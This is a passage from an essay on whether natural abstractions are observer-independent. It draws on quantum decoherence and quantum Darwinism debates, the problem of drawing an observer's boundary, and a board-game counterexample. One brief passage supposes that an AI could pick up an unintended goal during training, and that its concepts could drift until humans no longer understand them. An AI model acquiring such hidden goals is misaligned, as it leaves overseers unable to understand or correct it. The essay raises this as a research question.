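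Okon and Sudarsky report a possible reply, that one can always extend a quasiclassical realm into the future by using more quasiclassical variables. The extended set might fail to decohere in the far future, but not suddenly. That is true, and it shows that at least one quasiclassical continuation exists, which Dowker and Kent never denied. They object that nothing in the theory makes this continuation more real than those that aren't quasiclassical.

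Gell-Mann and Hartle could also avoid the problem by identifying the frog with its coarse-grained projections and ignoring the rest of the realm. There is then just one frog, and it can keep having quasiclassical experiences as long as *some* decoherent set contains its projections. According to Dowker and Kent, this is what Gell-Mann and Hartle had in mind. But this solution depends on which projections are the frog's, and no rule determines that.

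They give two examples of the trouble this causes. Suppose that one description of a person uses the average energy in each cell of a fine grid, and another uses the same grid shifted by half a cell. Neither description is a coarse-graining of the other. We would like to say that they describe the same person, but we need a general principle that tells us so. Next suppose that two incompatible sets describe an IGUS in exactly the same way for the first half of its life, and that the descriptions then slowly drift apart until they have nothing in common. Both show a creature gathering and using information. If it tries to predict its own future at the midpoint, which set should it use? The theory doesn't provide an answer, or even odds. (They also ask where the organism stops and its environment starts, which is a difficulty outside quantum theory as well.)

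Hartle's 2021 definition of an information gathering and utilizing system (IGUS) doesn't settle what counts as one. One of its three conditions is that the system makes a schema, a simplified model of its environment, but about a page later he writes that not every IGUS develops one. His example of a robot that photographs cards doesn't show how to recognize an IGUS in a realm without cards, because it assumes a world that already contains them.

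Dowker and Kent then try to build a precise theory that would support the evolutionary argument, and find two candidates. The first treats IGUSes as the fundamental objects. Each IGUS has its own set of histories and experiences one of them, selected at random. In this theory, one could study how IGUSes come to match quasiclassical variables better over time, so evolution would have a role in the explanation. But nothing guarantees that two IGUSes talking to each other experience the same conversation. The theory also doesn't explain why the world seems classical, because the answer depends entirely on which sets of projections count as IGUSes. Dowker and Kent conclude that "we have simply shifted the difficulty" into the definition of an IGUS.

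The second candidate treats quasiclassical realms as fundamental, and one history occurs by chance in each realm. Everyone in the realm shares that history, so no observer is alone in it. However, an IGUS can then exploit only quasiclassical variables. Evolution can still shape eyes and ears, but there are no alternative realms for it to select against, because the theory has assumed a classical-looking world from the start.

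A third idea was that creatures in different realms might share some variables. Gell-Mann and Hartle suggested that IGUSes in two overlapping realms could communicate, or at least infer each other's existence, through a coarse-graining that both realms contain. Dowker and Kent reply that this fails with three IGUSes. Each pair may have a consistent set of histories that describes both members, even though no joint probabilities for all three match the probabilities for every pair. Similarly, two coins can be arranged always to land on opposite sides, but with three coins this can't hold for every pair, because a coin has only two sides.

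That result counts against expecting abstractions to converge across realms. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to the same observables. In the quantum case, agents could satisfy that condition pairwise and still not share a common world.

Dowker and Kent also object that behavior doesn't determine experience. Even if we knew which projections describe a person's brain, we would need a theory that says which of them correspond to what the person sees, and nobody has one. This may be a serious problem for quantum mechanics, but it matters much less for natural abstractions, because the hypothesis is about the summaries a system uses to predict and act, and those are part of its behavior.

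Hartle's general answer is that one can understand, use and test the theory without settling these questions about IGUSes, since IGUSes are just one kind of complex system among many. Dowker and Kent would agree that the vagueness is harmless if IGUSes have no special role. But then IGUSes can't also be the reason we find ourselves in a quasiclassical realm.

### Selection needs somewhere to happen

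The chapter on histories in *The Nine Lives of Schroedinger's Cat* raises another objection. If IGUSes evolve to exploit a realm, which realm should we use to study their evolution?

Okon and Sudarsky develop this into a full argument. Natural selection requires a varied population, heredity, and an environment that affects which organisms reproduce. For example, frogs that can't catch flies must leave fewer tadpoles than frogs that can. But eating, dying and reproducing are events in a quasiclassical realm. In a realm made of scrambled fields, there is no fact about whether a frog caught a fly. An evolutionary explanation therefore can't assume the environment, because the environment is part of what it was supposed to explain.

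They conclude that the argument is at best an appeal to the anthropic principle. On that view, we experience a quasiclassical realm because creatures like us couldn't exist in any other kind. Rovelli similarly thinks we belong to a subsystem in which entropy increases because life requires increasing entropy.

Whether Okon and Sudarsky's charge of circularity is fair to Gell-Mann and Hartle depends on what evolution is supposed to select. If it selects the quasiclassical realm itself, the argument is circular. If the realm exists anyway and evolution selects only the senses and habits of creatures within it, the argument is ordinary biology and isn't circular. Much of Hartle's later writing fits this second reading. In a 2008 essay, he calls the quasiclassical realm a feature of the universe that we exploit rather than determine.

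Okon and Sudarsky also respond to this by asking what the point is of talking about other realms if no creature can ever choose or change its own. Hartle could answer that physicists use non-quasiclassical histories whenever they measure an electron's spin. But they measure it with an instrument whose pointer is quasiclassical, so the spin becomes part of our realm through its correlation with the pointer, and no one has to change realms.

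The anthropic version is not circular, but it explains why we are in a quasiclassical realm only if other realms contain few or no observers. Nobody has established that premise, and Hartle said he couldn't work out whether it holds. The 2016 essay only conjectures that highly predictable realms would contain IGUSes, because such realms have regularities a schema can use. That would make our realm a good place for observers, but it wouldn't rule out observers in other realms.

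*Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems* (2026) suggests that the existence of observers with good memories is a demanding condition even after someone has picked the realm. The paper considers histories that decohere only approximately, as realistic ones do. A space of a given dimension has room for far more nearly perpendicular branches than exactly perpendicular ones. Under one assumption about how the interference behaves, roughly equally classical histories can therefore far outnumber the branches whose observers have reliable records of what happened. The paper calls this the "branch selection problem" and stresses that it remains even if everyone agrees on the right coarse-graining. An anthropic argument would have to deal with it too.

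### A measure with no observer in it

If evolution can't select the realm, defenders need something else that can. Gell-Mann and Hartle recognized this in their 1989 paper, where they proposed looking for a measure of how classical each set of histories is, then seeing which sets score highest. It would be a "deeply important fact of the universe", they wrote, if one group of roughly equivalent sets scored much higher than all others. That group would be *the* quasiclassical realm, whatever any observer thought, and evolution would only have to explain why animals have senses that suit it.

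Hartle and Gell-Mann later proposed a score, Σ, whose definition doesn't involve eyes, ears or purposes. Because Σ favors sets of histories that a short program can describe, it also gives a reason to reject many of the gerrymandered variables that physical coupling alone couldn't exclude. For example, if a drum holds a million numbered balls, a program can specify the number of balls on the right in one line of code. Specifying how many balls from an arbitrary list of half a million are on the right takes about a million bits, because the program has to record whether each ball in the drum is on the list. If the two counts are about equally predictable and detailed, Σ strongly favors the first.

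Simplicity doesn't exclude everything unnatural, though. "How many of the odd-numbered balls are on the right?" is nearly as short as the first question.

The program length also depends on the choice of computer, and Hartle and Gell-Mann define it for a particular computer and for descriptions at a given level of detail, in a given language, with a given amount of background knowledge. A computer with the arbitrary list already in its memory could refer to it in a few characters. Such a computer seems rigged, and in practice Hartle and Gell-Mann measure simplicity in terms of the fields and laws of the fundamental theory, which contain no such list. This standard seems reasonable, and it leaves much less room for choice than the freedom to pick any variables, but it relies on the local form of physical law, as Wentworth did when he replied to his critics.

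The larger problem is that no one has yet been able to use the measure to single out a realm. In 2008, Hartle wrote that physicists had explored various measures without any completely satisfactory result. The 2021 paper suggests trying the score on a row of particles joined by springs, one of the simplest systems in physics, and says even that would probably be a major research effort. Dowker and Kent call the general idea attractive, but they had calculated the consistent sets only for tiny model systems, because the calculation becomes formidable above about three dimensions. They found no clue in those systems as to whether any measure would have a sharp peak.

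Hartle doesn't assume that it would. He imagines a universe in which bubbles of space with different low-energy physics contain different quasiclassical realms, perhaps with other kinds of IGUSes. Creatures in such bubbles would probably have different abstractions from ours because they live among different things. A defender of natural abstractions can accept that, since the hypothesis concerns observers who share an environment. Two incompatible realms that covered the *same* region of space and scored equally well would be much more damaging to the hypothesis.

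### The frog in a classical world

People who debate natural abstractions usually assume a world in which the frog either catches the fly or doesn't. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) notes that the histories approach includes classical theories with chance events as a limiting case. In that limit, different histories never interfere, so every question has a probability and one can ask them all together.

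Several of the objections then disappear. The particle was in one box, and every correct description places it there. What three observers see always has joint probabilities, because the microstate determines all of their observations. A creature at the midpoint of its life can't have two incompatible futures that are equally real. If the laws and conditions stay the same, variables that predicted their own future values before noon will still do so after noon.

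Okon and Sudarsky's charge of circularity also mostly disappears, because selection already has an environment to act in. Flies and ponds exist before any frog has eyes, and whether a frog starves doesn't depend on how anyone describes it.

Selection can favor one of the two observers in the four-state world. The first observer's light is on in a and b, and the second's is on in a and c. Suppose that food worth 3 units of energy appears whenever the world is in b, and that opening one's mouth uses 1 unit. The first observer, if it remembers yesterday's light, can identify b and opens its mouth once per cycle, for a net gain of 2 units. The second can't tell b from d, so it has to open its mouth in both and gains only 1. Over many generations the first kind of wiring should take over without anyone choosing it. The argument doesn't assume that ab|cd is a natural way to divide the world.

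If food now appears in both b and d, each observer makes a net gain of 4 per cycle, but the first needs a memory and the second doesn't. If memory uses up any of that gain, selection favors the second kind of wiring. So explaining the wiring by selection in a classical world is not circular, but what selection favors depends on where the food is.

Every real organism needs usable energy, which is local and physical, and light, heat and chemical concentrations carry information about where to find it. This gives a general reason for senses to respond to local densities of conserved or nearly conserved quantities. A creature that sensed only the gerrymandered count from a lottery drum could predict that count quite well, but the count would not help it find food. Evolution therefore provides a reason, missing from the physics of closed equations, for observers to use the variables that physics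 makes predictable. But this reason applies only to observers that evolved. An engineer can build a thermostat, or a lamp driven by a gerrymandered count, and attach a working IGUS to either one.

Dowker and Kent's complaint about definitions also applies in the classical world. The microstate determines everything that happens, but it has no labels marking which atoms make up a frog. Counting a frog's offspring requires treating many different arrangements of atoms as "another frog", which is a coarse-graining. A defender can reply that patterns which copy themselves become common whether or not anybody counts them, but with enough freedom to redescribe the microstate, one can find self-copying patterns almost anywhere, including in a box of gas at equilibrium. To exclude those, the defender has to say what makes a collection of atoms an organism without first assuming the variables in which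 organisms are easy to see.

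## Can the observer be marked off from the rest of the world without a prior choice?

The embedded-observer reply treats the observer and the rest of the world as two coupled systems, so it needs a boundary between them. Dowker and Kent ask where that boundary should go. A human observer could be everything inside the skin, the body plus enough of its surroundings to describe how information gets in, only the brain, or only part of what the brain does. They know of no principle for choosing one of these as the natural boundary, and they have trouble seeing how anyone could find one.

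A vague boundary between the observer and the rest of the world matters because the reply uses observers to define which abstractions are natural. On Soto's account, which Wentworth accepted, an abstraction is natural relative to S, the distinctions an observer can access. If moving the boundary changes S, it may also change which abstractions are natural.

### Two mugs and a thermal camera

Suppose someone fills two mugs from the same teapot and leaves them in a dark room. A surface at 70 °C gives off about 27 percent more heat radiation than one at 50 °C, but nearly all of it is infrared, which human eyes can't detect. So a person looks at the mugs through a thermal camera. Like many thermal cameras, it automatically adjusts its display so that the hottest thing in view is white and the coldest is black.

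| What counts as the observer | What crosses the boundary | Does S separate 50 °C tea from 70 °C tea? |
|---|---|---|
| Person and camera | Infrared from each mug | Yes, the sensor's readings differ |
| Person only | Visible light from the screen | No, the mugs are white either way |

Both rows describe the same room with the same camera in it, so the difference between them is not a physical change whose effects physics can explain, as giving someone a camera would be. Only the boundary has moved, which changes the coupling, S and the natural latents. The temperature of the tea is a natural latent over the two infrared readings, because either mug reveals it, but nobody can recover it from the two white patches on the screen.

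A similar problem arises with the eye alone. Moving the observer's boundary a fraction of a millimeter, from the retina's light-sensitive cells to the cells that carry signals to the brain, replaces many readings of brightness with readings of contrast. So the observer's readings depend on whether the observer is defined as the body or the brain.

The laws of physics don't mark the boundary. Chris Fields argues in *Decompositional equivalence* (2014) that fundamental interactions never depend on how anyone divides the world into subsystems. The total energy, which governs how everything moves, is a sum of terms for the parts and for the interactions between them, and the total stays the same however we group the terms. Counting an instrument or a sense organ as part of the observer makes no difference to what happens. This is a problem for premise 4 of the reply, which says that the laws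 of motion and the observer's physical construction together fix S. The laws apply to everything, so fixing S also depends on the observer's construction, which we can't describe until we know which atoms belong to the observer.

The choice of boundary has a limited effect, however, because a larger observer contains all the records of any smaller observer inside it. If the smaller observer can tell two states of the outside world apart, so can the larger one. Shrinking the observer therefore merges classes of microstates but never splits one. This dependence is much weaker than in Rovelli's box of balls, where different couplings gave counts that nobody could translate into one another.

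### Many copies of one fact

Wojciech Zurek has tried to explain how observers can agree about the world without anyone arranging that agreement in advance. In quantum mechanics, measuring an unknown state directly usually changes it, so a second observer may find something different. But people rarely measure things directly. They see a mug by the light that bounces off it, and different people receive different parts of that light.

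Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, calls the resulting theory quantum Darwinism. An object's surroundings constantly interact with it and carry away records of its state. Only certain states, called pointer states, survive this process unchanged, so only they can leave many copies of the same record. For everyday objects, pointer states have fairly definite positions.

*Decoherence, quantum Darwinism, and the generic emergence of our objective classical reality* (2018) illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic model in which each part of the environment makes a perfect record. Suppose an object is in a superposition of left and right, and N photons bounce off it. The combined state is then

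(|left⟩|l⟩|l⟩…|l⟩ + |right⟩|r⟩|r⟩…|r⟩)/√2,

where each |l⟩ or |r⟩ is the record in one photon. Someone who catches one photon learns which side the object is on, which is one bit. Someone who catches half of the photons still learns only that bit. In a graph of information against the number of photons caught, the curve jumps to one bit at the first photon and stays there until the last. With all N photons, the information shared with the object rises to two bits, because a joint measurement on the photons and the object could then reveal the superposition. In practice, some of the light always escapes.

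Real photons make poorer records, so an observer needs many of them, but many are available. Zurek says that sunlight makes 10¹⁴ copies per second of a small sphere's position. He also describes a 2019 experiment on a defect in a diamond, with four nearby carbon nuclei as its environment. The first nucleus measured supplied the most information about the defect, and each further one added less, as the theory predicts.

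Zurek thinks this redundancy is the basis of objectivity. With Harold Ollivier and David Poulin, he proposed that a property is objective when many observers can access it at once, discover it without prior knowledge of the system, and reach a consensus on it without prior agreement. Copies in the environment seem to meet all three conditions, since each observer can use up one set and leave the others intact.

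The pointer state is an approximate natural latent over the fragments of light, as Wentworth and Lorell define the term. Each fragment reveals the pointer state (redundancy), and the fragments are nearly independent once we know that state (mediation). If the explanation works without first dividing the world into object, environment and observers, the defender would have almost everything needed for the reply.

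### Copies of what?

Fields argues that treating observers as physical systems doesn't show that natural abstractions are independent of observer choices. In *Quantum Darwinism requires an extra-theoretical assumption of encoding redundancy* (2010), he grants that the mathematics shows how a state becomes objective by leaving many copies, but he argues that observers have to assume they are all copies of the same thing.

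Suppose two people in different places each catch some light and conclude that the object it came from is in the state "left." They might be looking at one object or at two objects in similar states. Fields (2010), in *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism*, asks what they would need to know to rule out the second possibility. Even a full list of the object's particles is not enough. The same mole of gold atoms could be a solid block about two centimeters across or a thin gas, which scatter light differently and have different pointer states.

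To calculate the pointer states, the observers would need the object's full quantum state, or the details of the forces inside it or between it and the light, none of which they can get from a distance. They could instead assume a spatial boundary around the object, as Fields says actual calculations do. A leading model of light scattering from dust, for example, describes a grain by its mass, electrical properties and center of mass. But observers who share such a boundary already agree on what the object is, which Zurek's definition forbids. Touching the object doesn't help, because they would still have to assume that the thing one of them touches is the thing the other is watching. Fields concludes that quantum Darwinism explains how an object that is already classical stays classical.

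Fields (2011), in *If physics is an information science, what is an observer?*, points out that physicists stipulate the boundary between an observer and its environment rather than determining it by experiment. He also cites a 1956 theorem by Edward Moore, which implies that no finite series of tests can identify an unknown machine from its outputs. For example, if one box flashes every time someone presses a button and another stops after a thousand flashes, nobody could tell them apart after 999 presses. Fields infers that observers must already carry information that lets them recognize what they are observing. Wentworth's argument about the baby and the apple has a similar conclusion.

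Zurek writes little about what an observer is. *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical* treats observers as open quantum systems that differ from others only in their ability to acquire, store and process information. In *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity*, Fields (2011) quotes Zurek as calling the observer's mind "a primitive notion." Fields also notes Zurek's 1998 remark that a compelling explanation of what systems are would be very useful.

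Fields sets a high standard of proof, though. Suppose the object moves left or right at random 20 times, and the two observers compare their notes. If they were watching unrelated objects, their records would match only about once in a million trials. They might still be watching two screens that show the same broadcast, but then the broadcast is what their records have in common. A natural latent has to account for what the records share, which doesn't require knowing where the object ends. So Fields's argument is less damaging to natural abstractions than to quantum Darwinism. But the observers' own boundaries remain unsettled, because someone still has to decide which records belong to which observer.

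### Kastner's charge and Zurek's answer

Ruth Kastner of the University of Maryland finds a circularity at an earlier stage. In the 1870s, Ludwig Boltzmann tried to prove from reversible mechanics that the entropy of a gas never decreases. His proof, the H-theorem, assumed that molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities. That assumption treats the two directions of time differently, so it already contained the irreversibility he meant to derive.

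Kastner (2014), in *'Einselection' of Pointer Observables*, argues that Zurek's approach makes the same kind of mistake. In a simple model, an object with two states interacts with n particles, each of which also has two. If each particle starts evenly split between its states, the interference between the object's two states shrinks by the factor

z(t) = cos(2g₁t) × cos(2g₂t) × … × cos(2gₙt),

where gⱼ is the strength of the interaction with particle j. With 20 particles and cosines of about 0.7, the factor is 0.0008, so the object looks classical. But if all the strengths were equal, the cosines would return to 1 or −1 together and the interference would come back in full. The result therefore relies on an environment of many separate particles with suitably random properties. Kastner thinks nobody is entitled to assume such an environment if the universe is a single entangled quantum state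 that never collapses.

Kastner quotes a defense by the physicist Maximilian Schlosshauer, who says that physical interactions select the pointer states on "observer-free grounds." Forces depend on a few quantities such as position, and these are the quantities that look definite to us. In the 2014 paper, Kastner accepts that the selection might be observer-free in this sense, but objects that the initial independence of the environment remains unexplained. She goes further in a letter to *Physics Today*, *Classical selection and quantum Darwinism* (Kastner 2015), where she says that physicists inevitably divide the world according to what a human observer could identify and measure, and calls the program "fatally circular." She adds that its supporters have not answered Fields.

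Zurek (2015), in a reply under the same title, first disputes the physics. He argues that random phases are typical but not necessary for decoherence, because a flow of information out of the object is enough. Correlations between an object and its environment make the calculations harder, he says, but don't prevent decoherence, which people who build quantum computers find hard to avoid.

He then defends the division into systems. Schrödinger's cat, he says, is obviously distinct from the nucleus that determines its fate. Without separate systems there would be no measurements, and so no measurement problem. If we need an assumption to state a problem, he argues, we can surely use it in the solution. The reply doesn't mention Fields by name. In the 2022 review, Zurek still lists the rule for combining subsystems among the basic postulates of quantum theory.

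This is a reasonable defense of quantum Darwinism as an account of measurement, but it doesn't help the embedded-observer reply. Critics of natural abstractions are asking who divided the world into parts, and a defender who postulates the division has conceded their point.

Zurek suggests that what counts as a system depends on the interactions that hold it together, which could help mark off the observer without a prior choice. He notes that molecules would fall apart if the forces between their atoms weakened. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so a molecule has a physical boundary that nobody chose. But cohesion and information can give different boundaries for an observer. A cochlear implant has an electrode inside the skull and a microphone outside it, and a magnet holds the microphone in place. A boundary based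 on cohesion would include the electrode as part of the person and leave out the microphone, although the wearer needs both to hear through the device.

### Could structure alone identify the observer?

Zurek and his critics agree that some variables represent the positions of particles. In *What makes you an observer?*, the physicist Cristi Stoica (2025) asks what makes those variables represent positions if the world consists only of relations and laws.

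The world that cycles through the microstates a, b, c and d shows the difficulty. Suppose we shift all the names one step, so that a is now called b, b is called c, and so on. The law of motion stays the same. Now suppose a light is on in the states called a and b, and off in the others. If the world is in the state we used to call b and now call c, the light is on under the old names and off under the new ones, and we can't use the law to decide which names are right.

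Stoica makes the same point about quantum theory. Let H be the Hamiltonian, the operator for total energy, which determines how the state changes over time. Infinitely many transformations U leave H unchanged. For any of them, replacing every position x by x′ = UxU† gives new variables in which H has the same form. Under one choice of variables, an observer correctly remembers a red apple in the kitchen, while under another, the same quantum state contains an identical pattern in a brain but the apple is green or missing.

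Adding the observer to the description doesn't settle which choice is right, because finding her brain requires already knowing which variables are the positions of its atoms. Stoica thinks natural selection doesn't settle it either, because although creatures with false beliefs may soon die, infinitely many other patterns with false beliefs exist at any moment. Since we do know things about the world, Stoica concludes that structure can't be all there is, and that something about the intrinsic nature of matter must make some of these patterns sentient observers and the rest copies without sentience.

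Part of this argument seems too strong. Stoica suggests that there is plenty of freedom to change the variables outside an observer while leaving H and the observer's own variables alone. But if A is one of the observer's variables, its value at a later time t is

A(t) = e^(iHt/ħ) A e^(−iHt/ħ).

Only A and H appear on the right-hand side, so a transformation that leaves both unchanged also leaves A(t) unchanged. It therefore can't alter how anything outside will ever affect the observer. If light from the apple is going to reach her eyes, the transformation must preserve the light's effect on them. This supports the embedded-observer reply, because it shows that the coupling ties an observer to particular outside variables.

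Stoica's second route also changes the observer's variables, so that a lookalike appears in a different set of variables. The calculation doesn't exclude that. A defender can exclude it by treating the positions as part of the physical theory, along with H, as most physicists do without comment. But then nobody can find the observer from the laws alone. The conclusion about sentience, like Dowker and Kent's point about experience, hardly affects natural abstractions.

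### A boundary that comes with the body

The philosopher Peter Evans, in *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (2025), accepts that the division between observer and world depends on the observer. He starts from Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, an interpretation in which a system's physical quantities have values only relative to another system that interacts with it. Any system can be an observer in this sense, even a single electron.

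The physicist Časlav Brukner objected that such an observer may not know anything definite. When two spins become entangled, we can describe the second as recording whether the first is up or down, or equally well as recording whether it is left or right. A spin can't hold both records at once, and nothing about the pair determines which one it holds. Decoherence normally determines this, but only after someone has divided the world into system, apparatus and environment.

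Evans argues that an agent's body divides the observer from the rest of the world. Every instrument, including an eye, responds to only some variables, and people design new instruments to fit the senses they already have. A thermal camera, for example, has a screen because its users can see visible light. So an agent is not free to divide the world however it likes. Agents with similar bodies and tools, at a similar scale, will share a division and therefore a classical world. Evans counts humans as one such class and leaves open whether artificial systems or extraterrestrials would belong to it.

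This position is the closest of these to the embedded-observer reply, but Evans draws a different conclusion from it. He agrees that the division is neither arbitrary nor up to the observer, but infers that quantum mechanics is a peculiarly human description of the world. His account starts with agents who already have bodies. It explains how a body divides up everything else, but not what makes certain atoms a body or when a tool becomes part of one. Evans says he has only rearranged the measurement problem, because it remains open which interactions count as involving an agent.

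### How exact does the boundary have to be?

The most practical answer is that the boundary doesn't need to be exact if small changes to it make almost no difference. Suppose it is unclear whether a person ends at the skin or includes the nearest millimeter of air. That layer weighs about two grams, and warming it by one degree takes about two joules, which a resting body gives off in a fiftieth of a second. Changes in heat flow slower than this cross both boundaries almost unaltered, so S for warmth is almost the same with either boundary.

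Zurek defends the division between observer and observed in a similar way. The physicist John Bell had mocked it as a "shifty split," because physicists could put it almost anywhere between the object and the observer's mind. Zurek treats this freedom as an advantage, because the split's exact position doesn't matter. In the photon model, an observer who counts one more photon, or a thousand more, as part of her own records still has one bit about the object. The split can move anywhere along the flat part of the curve without changing what she knows. *Worlds in the Everett Interpretation* similarly says that the choice of brain states for describing an observer is highly arbitrary, but that a useful choice must respect the distinctions decoherence has already produced.

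This answer is good where it applies, and one can check whether it does without first deciding which abstractions are natural. The check is to move the boundary slightly, recompute S, and see what has changed. In the room with the tea, the positions of the mugs pass because they are present in the infrared, on the screen, in the retina and in the optic nerve. The temperature of the tea fails because it is lost between the camera's sensor and its screen. Moving the boundary a short distance can therefore make a large difference when something in between discards or mixes information, as sense organs do extensively.

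The curve is flat only over a limited range of boundaries. If we shrink the observer to one nerve cell, it registers almost nothing about the mugs, and if we expand it to include the whole room, there is no coupling left between the observer and the mugs. A reasonable boundary lies between these extremes, but more than one region there may be stable. An ant colony can find the shorter of two paths to food even though no single ant compares them, so the colony's S contains a distinction that no ant's does. An ant's S hardly changes if we include a millimeter of air around the ant, and the colony's hardly changes if we leave out a few stray workers. Tolerating fuzzy edges gives us a usable boundary for each, but it doesn't tell us whether the observer is the ant or the colony.

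## Does being embedded also settle which questions an observer asks?

Suppose we agree to draw the observer's boundary around the colony rather than the ant, and the dynamics then fixes S. This still leaves open what the colony uses S for. Two observers with the same body and senses can want to predict different things, and a summary that suits one may leave out what the other needs.

Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, noted that this affects the definition he and Wentworth had agreed on. If a natural abstraction only has to summarize what S reveals about some variable the observer cares about, it depends on the observer's goals as well as its senses. His example is an agent who cares about the position of one gas particle, which is unrelated to pressure. Chaos mostly prevents that agent from tracking the particle, but many other observers can track the unusual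 things they care about.

### Goals within reach of the senses

Soto suggested that evolution narrows the range of goals. If an animal's goal lay outside S, the animal could never tell whether it was getting closer, so the machinery for pursuing that goal would be useless. We should therefore expect evolved creatures to want things they can track.

*Why does generalization work?* (Soto, 2024) adds that air pressure is easy for people to track and can also kill them for the same reason. A human body is a large-scale pattern, so it shares a lot of information with other large-scale patterns, such as air pressure. The pressure at the top of Everest is about a third of that at sea level, and someone flown straight there would pass out within minutes. The exact position of one electron is hard to track, and it almost never affects whether someone lives or dies.

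Embodiment does give observers some questions they didn't choose, since anything with a body to keep intact has a reason to ask what could break it. But Soto concludes that other creatures might consist of patterns we can't recognize, in the same underlying physics, and be threatened by quantities that look like noise to us. A commenter asked for an example that wasn't just two unconnected worlds side by side. Soto answered that he did mean unconnected worlds, in the sense that they share no information.

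Designed agents fit his suggestion less well. An engineer can tell a robot whose only sensor is a thermometer to keep the radiation in a room low. The robot would do badly and nobody would order another, so designers also select agents, in a way. However, they select for what *they* can check. If an inspector with a Geiger counter decides which robots stay in production, the goal has to lie within the inspector's S, whether or not it lies within the robot's. A designed agent, such as a thermostat, also doesn't need its own survival as a goal.

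*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) argues that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. If that's right, the questions these systems share with us may come from training on human data more than from being physical.

Even for animals, the suggestion only limits which questions an observer can ask. An observer that can see 36 squares, each black or white, can tell apart 2³⁶ boards, or about 69 billion. Every way of splitting those boards into two groups gives a yes-or-no question that the observer could check.

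### Two players, one board

Alfred Harwood's main example in *Abstractions are not Natural* uses a board like this, six squares by six. A player sees the whole board and moves a cursor one square at a time. The player can flip the square under the cursor between white and black. After a million steps, the player gets a score and the board resets to a random pattern.

System A earns a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. System B earns a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the central four-by-four block. Both must use programs too short to store a separate instruction for every square.

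| Squares | Number | A wants | B wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Top half, center | 8 | Black | Black |
| Bottom half, center | 8 | White | Black |
| Bottom half, rim | 10 | White | White |

Harwood expects A to form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "center". He didn't train the systems, but the prediction is hard to doubt, because A's shortest program has to check which half the cursor is in and B's doesn't. The two sets of categories are also unrelated in Soto's sense. Eight of the 18 squares in each half are central, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the center. A board that is perfect for A gives B 18 points out of 36, the average for a random board.

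This is a better counterexample than the one-particle agent. The players have the same senses, world and memory limits. Both goals pass Soto's test because both players can see every square.

Harwood considers ways to save the hypothesis. One is to prove that an agent can't do better than chance at a goal unless the goal can be stated in natural abstractions. Something like this is true of the tenth bit of a gas particle's position, but on the board both players can get perfect scores. Another idea, which he credits to a colleague, is that small changes to a goal should change the abstractions only slightly, and that only a very different goal would change them a lot. The first claim seems right, since a player that wanted A's pattern with one square reversed could use A's halves and remember one exception. The second looks doubtful here, because B's goal is about as simple as A's.

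### Are the players part of nature?

A commenter replied to Harwood that the answer depends on what we count as part of nature. If nature includes only the board, none of the four categories is natural, because they come from the players' goals. If nature includes the players, or at least their goals, then A's halves are natural whenever A is playing, and B's rim and center are natural whenever B is. If both play on the same board, all four are natural, because each player has to predict the other.

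The definition of a natural latent supports much of this. The game starts from a random board, so the squares are independent, and the only natural latent over them is a constant. Now suppose you find a finished board and don't know which of the two systems played. If it was A, every column has three black squares above three white ones. If it was B, no column does. Any single column therefore reveals who played, and once you know that, the columns have nothing more to tell you about each other. The player's identity is a natural latent over the six columns. (Over the six rows it fails the strict condition, because the bottom row is white either way.)

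The commenter also has a point about the shared board. B will keep undoing A's work on 18 squares and leave the other 18 alone. The disputed squares are the rim squares in the top half and the center squares in the bottom half, so the shortest way for A to remember them uses B's categories along with its own. Harwood said that two systems need similar goals to converge on similar abstractions, but here two systems with unrelated goals would have a reason to learn the same four categories.

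This gives the embedded-observer reply some real support. A's goal becomes a fact about a physical system rather than something a describer supplies, and anyone who has to deal with A has reason to learn it. Similarly, a traveler who thinks national borders are arbitrary still has to know where they are.

But I think this reply weakens the word "natural" more than it helps. An engineer could build a player for any of the 69 billion possible target patterns, and each pattern would become natural as soon as someone switched on its player. Rovelli's box of balls had the same problem, with a small ball for every grouping. What counts as natural would also change whenever somebody's goals changed, which is close to the opposite of the hypothesis. The defender can't easily go back to treating the board alone as nature, because the reply starts from the premise that observers are part of the world.

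The commenter partly concedes this when discussing honeybees, which use dances to tell each other where food is. Harwood had pointed out that people learn the bees' categories only if they care about understanding bees, and that learning them took years of study. The commenter agrees that, on the wider view of nature, these categories are natural for anyone who wants to understand bees, but "in a trivial way".

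A stricter use of the word would cover only what observers have to track regardless of which players are present. On the board, that might include the cursor's position and the color of the square under it, which A and B both need.

### Goals that arrive late

Wentworth's defense is that capable agents need many such things. Soto had asked why Wentworth wasn't worried about goals, since an AI might pick up a goal about "molecular squiggles" during training, and its concepts might then change to suit that goal until people could no longer understand them.

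Wentworth began his answer with agents that don't learn their immediate goals until late. He compared this to a game whose players learn how to win only when it is well under way. Until then, a player can still gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. It needs a broad model of its world because it doesn't yet know what its goal will require. Many goals require the same means, so agents with different goals will also ask many of the same questions. An agent this general can also learn any natural abstraction it lacks when it needs it.

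Work on perception gives some support to the first step. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, used simulations of evolution to argue that creatures need senses that represent things as they are if their goals change but their senses can't. For example, an eye that registered only how good a pond was for drinking would be little use when the animal wanted to wade across.

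The mathematical part is the Gooder Regulator theorem, from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021). Its name refers to a theorem by the cybernetics researchers Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who said that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth objected that their proof would count a device that merely copied its input as a model.

In his version, an agent first sees some data d and stores a memory M(d). Later it learns which game it is playing, and then it acts using only the memory and the new information. Let W be the state of the system that the games are about. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* assumes that the agent plays optimally, that it has to carry information forward from the first stage, and that it stores as little as it can. The last condition is that the games are varied enough. Whenever two possible data sets d and d′ would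 justify different beliefs about W, at least one game must call for different play. Then

M(d) = M(d′) exactly when P(W | d) = P(W | d′).

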